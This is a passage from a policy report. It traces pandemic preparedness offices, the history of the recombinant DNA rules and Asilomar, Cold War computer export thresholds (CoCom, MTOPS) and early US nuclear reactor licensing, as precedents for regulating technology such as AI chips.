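To end the cycle of opening and closing White House pandemic offices, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022, so that no president could abolish it alone. The office, which could have up to 25 employees, opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician. The statute kept the office in existence but could not require a president to staff or consult it, and in 2025 the second Trump administration left it almost empty. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity expert expected to lead it, resigned that July.

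BARDA kept its staff but lost part of its work. In May 2025 the health department canceled Moderna's contracts for a bird flu vaccine, worth up to $766 million. In August it began to wind down 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, on vaccines that use messenger RNA to make cells produce a harmless piece of a virus. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines do not protect effectively against upper airway infections, and the department said it would fund other methods.

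Kennedy's complaint has some basis, because protection against mild COVID-19 did fade within months. But protection against severe illness lasted much longer, and the main advantage of messenger RNA in a new pandemic is speed. A volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which is made without chicken eggs, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Companies will keep some messenger RNA capacity for commercial reasons, but they have little incentive to develop vaccines against viruses that are not yet spreading among people, which is the work BARDA exists to fund.

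International preparation has also been slow. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a pandemic agreement in 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. The United States did not vote and left the WHO in January 2026. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

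The details of this exchange are to be set out in an annex, which was still unfinished in late 2026. Poorer countries want binding contracts so that they are not last in line again for vaccines made from samples they supplied. Richer countries with large drug industries worry that strict terms would slow research and drive companies away. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

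## Rules for recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. They called the spliced molecules recombinant DNA, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. The US government set strict rules before the research had harmed anyone, and relaxed most of them within six years as such accidents came to look unlikely.

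### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the viral DNA would reproduce in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), when the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan, he telephoned Berg to object. Berg made the hybrid DNA but did not put it into bacteria.

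By 1974 several other groups were planning similar work. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that can pass between bacteria). The signers admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write safety rules and oversee experiments to measure the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

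The pause lasted until a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Attendance was by invitation, and 21 of the 155 participants were journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to resume work without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, who worked in Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the research carried no hazard. He also promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

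On the third evening, lawyers explained how accident victims could sue a laboratory, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they approved a provisional statement, with only four or five hands raised against it. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

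### Matching containment to risk

The conference's main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody could measure the risk yet, protection would be strictest at the start and change with the evidence. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example | Laboratory | Bacteria or virus carrying the DNA |
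|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, no food, prompt disinfection | No special strain |
| Low | DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | Limited entry, no pipetting by mouth | Safest strain available |
| Moderate | DNA from birds and mammals | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure below that outside | Strain that grows poorly outside the laboratory |
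| High | Genes that could make a microbe severely harmful | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste | Strain that has passed rigorous tests |

The examples were conjectures. Mammal DNA ranked above frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, issued the first full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, as NIH (1976) acknowledged in its announcement. They rated laboratories from P1 to P4 and the weakened strains of *E. coli* from EK1 to EK3, with higher numbers meaning greater protection. A scientist could sometimes trade one kind of protection for the other. Someone cloning random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, could use a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

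In an EK2 strain, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA under test conditions meant to resemble the outside world. A milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so up to about ten of the bacteria in a one-milliliter spill could perpetuate the DNA, and up to about 100,000 in a ten-liter spill. This helps explain why the guidelines banned cultures larger than ten liters if the bacteria could make a harmful product. The guidelines also banned work with DNA from the most dangerous germs, the cloning of genes for potent toxins, and the release of modified organisms into the environment.

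The guidelines had no force of law, but NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, and a committee at each institution checked the work. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies adopted the same rules for research they funded and that most companies complied voluntarily.

### Testing the worst case

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led the best-known test of the danger. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents and can infect mice even in tiny doses. If bacteria carrying tumor-virus DNA could infect a mammal, the researchers should see infection in mice exposed to bacteria carrying polyoma DNA.

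The tests started slowly, partly because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory and hardly any existed. The strict early rules thus delayed the evidence that NIH needed to decide whether to relax them. Time's *Doomsday* described one of the first P4 laboratories, a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus, where "worst case" experiments were to begin that summer. The polyoma work eventually took place at Fort Detrick, a former germ-warfare center in Maryland.

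Rowe and Martin's team inserted the complete polyoma genome into plasmids and put these into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice became infected with polyoma. The purified plasmid DNA did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA free.

They also tested two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end in a virus that infects bacteria. An animal cell can recombine the two copies to release one complete genome. Injections of this material infected some mice, but it was far less infectious than ordinary polyoma. The researchers concluded that a tumor virus put into *E. coli* was much less dangerous than the virus itself, which scientists already handled in ordinary laboratories.

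Critics objected to the choice of bacteria. Grist, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, quotes the transcript of a meeting about the design of the tests, in which one participant conceded that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but thought it would be a political mistake. The transcript also includes the remark "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some animals developed tumors after receiving the weakened bacteria, yet NIH declared at a 1979 press conference that "this form of research is perfectly safe."

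That announcement overstated the results. The mice may have escaped infection only because the bacteria were weakened. The tests also could not rule out harm from other genes, such as those for toxins or hormones. But the tests did make one prominent fear, an epidemic of cancer spread by gut bacteria, much less plausible.

### How the rules loosened

NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, before it had announced the polyoma results. By then American scientists had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA projects without a known illness. This record alone was weak evidence of safety. The projects had taken place under strict containment, and if each had a 1.2% chance of making someone ill, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no illness in 250 projects.

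Better evidence came from studies of *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most laboratories used. The strain was taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, two British scientists had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and dismissed the idea that K-12 could accidentally become a dangerous epidemic germ. Fredrickson thinks the Asilomar participants had some of the same information but too little time to absorb it.

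The 1978 guidelines also added a procedure for changing them. NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. Further changes soon followed:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which was the host in about 80% of all studies. Many scientists now had to notify only their local committee.
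- In November 1980 it lowered the requirements for other hosts and simplified the paperwork again.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organize Asilomar, wanted to relax the rules further. In April 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group objected, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of some experiments. The RAC chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and NIH adopted it that April.

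In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills to control the research by law, ranging from a complete moratorium to licenses for researchers and laboratories, but none reached a vote of either house. A license law might have protected the public better if the danger had been real, because it could have bound private companies too. But it would have been much harder to relax every year or so than guidelines that NIH could amend after a month's notice.

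### From bacteria to patients

In the 1980s, as its work on bacteria shrank, the RAC turned to human gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients to treat disease. This was mission creep, but NIH expanded the committee's role openly, and the new work had some value. The committee discussed proposals in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to clear the trials, reviewed them in private. In February 1990, for example, the RAC considered extending an experiment that put a marker gene into cancer patients.

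Researchers disliked needing two federal reviews. In July 1996 NIH proposed to terminate the RAC (*Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The plan drew 71 written comments from companies, patient groups, ethicists and others, according to NIH (1997). NIH kept a smaller committee, which could still discuss unusual trials but no longer approve or reject them.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that researchers across the field had failed to report many serious side effects to NIH, and support for public oversight revived. But NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had reviewed the Pennsylvania trial in 1995, so a second federal review did not guarantee safety.

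In December 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that the RAC review a trial only if other regulators could not assess it adequately and it involved something unfamiliar, such as a new way of delivering genes. NIH narrowed the committee's role accordingly in 2016. In April 2019, 23 years after first proposing to abolish the committee, NIH ended its review of individual trials, renamed it, and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging biotechnologies. By then the FDA had licensed several gene therapies and had years of experience with trials.

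### What survives, and what NIH wants to change

The laboratory guidelines are still in force, and the local committees still operate, now under the name Institutional Biosafety Committees. NIH can still tighten the rules, and in 2024 it added requirements for organisms with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would.

NIH began an overhaul of its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). One change had already taken effect that June, when local committees had to start posting their meeting minutes publicly, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Most of the other changes are still proposals. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would replace the guidelines, and the public had until October 19, 2026, to respond.

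The current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. The draft would cover all laboratory research with biological hazards to people, including unmodified germs, but would drop genetically modified plants. Review would have three tiers. NIH and the local committee would both have to approve the riskiest work, such as research on new agents with no established containment level. The full local committee would review most other research, and one member or a small group could approve low-risk work. The current rules do not allow this last kind of approval (NIH, 2026). Local committees would also stop reviewing some human trials, mainly those of products that cannot replicate, spread from the patient or insert themselves into the patient's DNA.

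The draft would also create a national center to collect reports of accidents and near misses. Laboratories could report near misses confidentially, and NIH could not use those reports to punish a laboratory unless someone had been infected or an organism had escaped. Such reports could help researchers estimate the chance of a serious accident.

A separate White House policy from July 2026 restricts experiments that could make germs more dangerous, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

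### The dispute over Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of flexible precaution. Scientists paused some experiments before anyone was hurt, resumed them under strict rules and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Fredrickson warns against judging the conference by the absence of accidents since, because the participants could not have known how things would turn out. Judged by what they knew at the time, their decision still looks sound, since nobody could rule out an epidemic and the pause delayed some experiments by only about seven months.

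Critics objected at the time that the people who wanted to do the research were deciding how safe it was. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. They also lacked some relevant expertise. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked members of one panel whether they had handled germs that cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists.

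NIH later involved more people in its decisions. Before issuing the 1976 guidelines, it held public meetings with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that the ethicist Daniel Callahan favored caution and asked whether scientists should have to prove the work safe or the public should have to prove it harmful. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that escaped organisms, unlike the pesticide DDT, would keep multiplying after production stopped. In December 1978 the RAC gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists, but the main decision, to go ahead with containment, had been made almost four years earlier.

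The exclusion probably did little harm to the technical rules, since later evidence showed they were too strict. It mattered more for the questions of whether to do the research at all and who should bear the burden of proof, which experiments on mice could not settle. It also left few people with both the skill and the motive to look for reasons to tighten the rules, because most experts on the risk wanted to do the research.

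The complaint about paperwork is also partly right. NIH adjusted the containment levels quickly, but it continued to decide which experiments needed review by whether they used recombinant DNA. In 1990 its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was still considering whether to revise the 1976 definition of recombinant DNA. Under this approach, a local committee may have to hold a full meeting about a harmless modified cell, while the guidelines do not cover a dangerous natural virus in the next laboratory. Other rules may apply to the virus, but NIH did not propose to close the gap in its own rules until 2026, more than four decades after it had exempted most research with E. coli K-12.

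## Cold War controls on computer exports

NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules after a month's notice because Congress had never written them into law. American limits on computer exports were almost as flexible at first, but in 1997 Congress wrote part of them into law, which made them slower to change. These limits are a close precedent for current rules that use computing power as a threshold for regulating AI chips and models. They grew out of a Western effort, begun in 1949, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies.

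### How CoCom worked

NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers, so it relied on better technology as a "force multiplier", according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). This strategy would fail if Western companies sold the same technology to the other side. Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell. It started work in January 1950 with seven members. According to Mastanduno, it eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia.

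No treaty established CoCom, and its decisions had no legal force. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) attributes its early unity to US aid. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, and under a later US law, countries that sold restricted goods could lose their aid. By 1955 this trade was worth more than the aid, but the members stayed. They met in secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw.

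CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members needed permission to sell some of the industrial goods, could sell others only in limited quantities, and had to monitor how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 149 by 1976.

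A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could take the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so every member had a veto. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also made many of the requests, because it led the world in computers, which made up 63% of the value of approved requests that year. A government could allow a vetoed sale by citing its national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years.

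The rejections probably understate the veto's effect, since governments often settled difficult cases privately before they reached the committee. The process was also slow. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, but CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most US export cases. The US government caused the worst delays.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the Cold War, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. In November 1993 the 17 governments decided to end it, and it closed on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history. They continued to apply its lists under their own laws while they negotiated a successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is named after the Dutch town where the governments had confirmed their decision to end CoCom.

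The new arrangement is much looser, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Members tell each other about sensitive sales twice a year and about refusals within 60 days, but each government decides for itself what to license, so another member may make a sale that the United States refuses.

The lists, the national licensing offices and the habit of sharing information therefore outlasted the veto. This fits Lewis's finding that governments end organizations more readily than the tasks those organizations perform. Governments also kept most of what they would need to make controls stricter again. The veto would be the hardest part to restore, because every member would have to let the others block its companies' sales.

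The loss of the veto mattered less at first for powerful computers because few countries made them. The United States and Japan already had a separate agreement on supercomputers, dating from 1984. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones.

### Measuring a supercomputer

Until the mid-1980s the United States restricted the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. By then manufacturers around the world were selling millions of personal computers through many dealers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up controlling machines such as the IBM PC-XT. To keep restricting the most powerful computers, officials had to decide which machines qualified. The United States and Japan at first used an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest machines.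 In 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical threshold (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995).

The number was a computer's "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It combined how fast the machine's processors could carry out different kinds of operation and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. Engineers calculated it from the hardware's specifications instead of timing a real program. They could therefore compare very different machines, but the result did not reflect software and barely reflected how fast data moved inside the computer.

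In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell computers of any power without a license to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. They could sell almost none to Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel.

The table shows how the limits changed. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are the official definition of a supercomputer, and the later ones are the limits above which a sale to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a license.

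| Limit announced | MTOPS | Ordinary machines while it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded the limit by early 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold multiprocessor machines, mid-1995: 4,000–5,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Laptop due in fall 1999: over 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Power Mac G4 desktop, August 1999: 2,775 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Fastest mass-market chip, August 2000: 3,000–4,000 |
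| August 2000 | 28,000 | Four-chip computer due in fall 2000: about 24,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-chip computer due in early 2001: 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktops, 2004: 6,000–12,000 |
| 2006 | New measure replaced MTOPS | |

In 1994 the United States wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996 to 2002 the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold. Military buyers faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 in 1999, until the government abolished the distinction in August 2000.

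### Between what could be controlled and what mattered

The 1996 limits came largely from the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman's group argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if some important military problems require such computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can keep the machines from those countries.

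A sensible threshold therefore lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the power of the best computer that governments cannot realistically keep from a determined buyer, either because dealers sell it everywhere or because the buyer's country makes its own. Controlling weaker computers burdens exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the least power needed for the important military uses still out of the buyer's reach, because a higher threshold would allow exports that make those uses possible.

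In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research uses needed about 7,000 MTOPS and that a group of battlefield uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore be above the lower bound and below what either group needed.

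The gap was likely to close, because ordinary computers keep improving while better software reduces the computing power needed for a given task. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A limit of 7,000 would therefore be obsolete within about two years, so they urged the government to review the limit at least once a year.

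The administration set the threshold at 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. The military figure was far below the study's estimate of what was controllable, and officials could not explain it to GAO.

GAO also found that the study offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The study suggested that tracking machines becomes difficult once a manufacturer has sold between 200 and several thousand of them, a range too wide to base a policy on. It also did not assess what China or Russia could do with the computers. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary information.

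The two sides also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO asked whether China could buy a comparable machine from a non-American company without restrictions, and concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available that way. The Commerce Department, which thought such machines were widely available by 1997, counted the whole world market, including secondhand American computers and mail-order dealers. Both could be right, because if American companies make nearly all the machines, the government can control the first sale but may still lose track of a computer when its first owner replaces it.

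In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Powerful computers had plenty of military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that denying a controllable level of computing power would hold back.

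### Congress adds a waiting period

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. This was often difficult in China, where many state companies had close ties to the army. License approvals fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. IBM computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov without a license, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute.

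Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. The act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required an exporter to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

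Notices were a sensible answer to the exporters' problem because the government knew more about the buyers than they did. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* reports that the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries from November 1997 to August 1999, and that only 141 of them (3.4%) required a license. Most sellers therefore faced a short delay instead of a full review.

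Congress had fixed the 2,000 MTOPS level in law. The president could raise it only by sending Congress a report on which other countries sold comparable machines, every military use of computers up to the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new level took effect six months after the report.

Congress had some reason to be cautious, since it is hard to get a computer back after a bad sale. The United States spent two years trying to recover the IBM machines from Sarov, but in the end Russia only moved them to a commercial center in the same town.

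### The desktop supercomputer of 1999

By mid-1999 ordinary computers were about to pass the 2,000 MTOPS limit. Clinton (1999) said in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* that an inexpensive desktop now had "the number-crunching ability of a supercomputer." His chief of staff told reporters that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed the limit by fall, according to a transcript from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which issued licenses.

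Commerce raised the licensing limit for military buyers from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS on August 3, but the threshold for advance notices was to rise to 6,500 only about 180 days after the president's report of July 26 (Federal Register, 1999). For nearly six months, exporters therefore had to give advance notice before exporting machines that the administration no longer thought needed a license, even for a military buyer.

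Apple released its Power Mac G4 on August 31. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. Apple ran a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks and called PCs with Intel's Pentium chips "harmless", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. For Tier 3 countries, the law required only a notice, and a license if an agency objected, though Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* calls the restriction a ban.

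### Why the limits lagged

The long gaps between reviews did more harm than the waiting period, which is the most obvious cause of the delay. If ordinary computers double in power every 18 months, a limit that was right when the president proposed it would be about 20% too low six months later, and one left unchanged from January 1996 to July 1999, as the Tier 3 limits were, would be 80% too low. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that the government tended to postpone reviews until industry pressure built up.

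In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies report had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and discussed indexing them. An indexed limit would have risen automatically with some measure of the computers on sale, keeping pace with the lower bound. But it could also have risen past the point where a computer became useful for a dangerous purpose, so officials would still have had to watch the upper bound.

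The waiting period mattered more once reviews became more frequent. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal*, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports welcomed one of the increases but said that chips due in the next few months would soon make it obsolete. In August 2000 the administration immediately raised the licensing limit to 28,000 MTOPS. The notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001, although computers with four ordinary chips were about to reach 24,000.

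The White House (2000) asked Congress to cut the wait to one month, but that October Congress cut it to 60 days. At the same assumed rate of progress, a limit would be about 7% too low after 60 days, which is a small error to accept in order to give Congress a chance to object.

The administration's required report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). Officials set the limit mainly by asking manufacturers which machines they would soon sell in large numbers. In effect, they used Goodman's lower bound and neglected the upper one. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO also asked for a more thorough analysis of the January 2002 increase.

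Obsolete limits also wasted inspectors' time. The 1997 law required officials to visit every computer above the notice level after delivery to a Tier 3 country. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some for machines no longer powerful enough to need controls, while China was refusing access to some advanced computers. A completed visit usually confirmed only where a computer was. Determining how its owner used it would have required experts and a close look at its data.

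### Clusters of ordinary machines

A limit on individual computers works only if buyers cannot get the same power from several smaller ones. By 1999 engineers had linked readily available parts into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the United States set in August 2000. In theory, about 20 of the fastest mass-market chips would have been enough. A computer center in India on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was advertising clusters of workstations.

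Clusters could only partly replace supercomputers. They work well when a problem divides into parts that processors can solve separately. If the processors must exchange results at every step, they spend much of their time waiting for data, and the connections between them matter more than how fast each processor runs. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

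The MTOPS figure reflected these differences poorly and was unreliable even for single machines. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its calculated figure by a factor of two. GAO concluded that the measure was outdated and the control system ineffective. Commerce's technical advisers had examined three other measures of computing power, but none solved the problem of clusters.

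Outside experts disagreed about what should replace the limits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wanted to abolish them because no single number could describe a system's performance. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred controls on software. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none. Their argument was reasonable in 1995, when the most powerful systems were still mostly single machines, but it was much weaker once a buyer could get around the limit by ordering more machines.

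### What the controls delayed

Goodman and colleagues thought the Cold War controls had worked "beyond reasonable expectations", since there were few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Observers whom GAO cited in 1998 put Russia 3 to 10 years behind the West in computers. Russian manufacturers also suffered from economic problems and a lack of customers, so the controls do not explain the whole gap.

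The best argument for keeping controls in the 1990s was that powerful computers could help other countries develop nuclear weapons. A 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that they could help China's program most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. China had data from earlier tests, and with enough computing power its scientists could use that data to simulate new designs. Russia would have gained less because it had already tested so much. A country building its first simple bomb could do so with personal computers. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 report on Chinese acquisition of American technology, judged that China was already using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work.

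GAO's *Export Controls* found in 1998 that the government had not identified how particular countries might use powerful computers for military purposes other than nuclear weapons, or what performance those uses would require.

The controls could only cause a delay, and Goodman's forecast allows a rough estimate of its length. In that forecast, the performance of uncontrollable computers rises from 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 7,500 around the start of 1997 and 16,000 at the end of 1999, which implies that it would pass 10,000 in early 1998. Controls could therefore have delayed the battlefield uses that needed 10,000 MTOPS by less than three years. That delay might matter a great deal if a rival was close to an important weapon, but very little if the rival lacked the test data, software or engineers to use the computer.

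The cost of the controls is also hard to estimate. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate, cited in *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, put the loss to American exporters at $9.3 billion a year, but this covered export controls on all technology. By fiscal 2004, license applications for computer equipment, technology and software going to China were worth only $35 million. That figure leaves out sales that companies never attempted, but it suggests that the controls had become weak and cost exporters little, because the limit had risen far above what most customers wanted.

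### The law outlasts its measure

In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard was left. He kept them because the 1997 law required them, and advised the next administration to seek the law's repeal. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

President George W. Bush raised the export limit to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004, 16 to 32 new desktops had that much theoretical computing power combined. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted adjusted peak performance, which counts trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, and the United States switched to it in 2006. Its higher range suited the supercomputers of the day, but it still measured theoretical speed.

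GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress on the new limit again did not fully meet the law's requirements. In June 2017, almost twenty years after Congress passed the law, President Trump signed a memorandum delegating the writing of these reports to the secretary of commerce.

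## Nuclear power licensing and accident insurance

The case for controlling computer exports weakened as powerful machines became common, but the danger from a nuclear reactor does not fade with time in the same way. A large reactor running today holds as much radioactive material as one of the same size did in 1970. The United States began licensing private reactors in the 1950s, before it had had a serious accident at a civilian reactor, and few people have since argued that it should stop. People have long disputed whether the rules fit the danger and how much they add to the price of electricity.

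### Licensing without standards

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors for the first time. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the government's nuclear program, responsible for both promoting the new industry and protecting the public from it. President Eisenhower wanted minimal regulation, and in 1955 the AEC's general manager told the commissioners to stay out of the companies' business as far as they could.

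A company needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. It first sent the AEC a report on the planned reactor's hazards, which the staff and a committee of outside experts reviewed. The AEC issued the construction permit if it had reasonable assurance that the reactor would be safe, or that the company could solve any remaining problems during construction. Some years later, the company submitted a final report and applied for the operating license.

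The reviewers had no fixed standards to apply. Companies were proposing many different designs, and engineers did not yet fully understand how steel behaved under stress in a reactor or how water reacted with uranium and zirconium. The AEC therefore judged each design separately. It kept its staff's safety analyses secret, so opponents rarely knew enough to object until it had issued a permit.

In 1956 the expert committee concluded that it lacked the information to be confident that the Fermi reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC granted a permit anyway, on condition that the company answer the open questions before running the reactor. The dispute over the permit led Congress in 1957 to make the committee, now called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, permanent by law. Congress also required public hearings on license applications, even when nobody objected. Some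 of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radioactivity.

### What WASH-740 estimated

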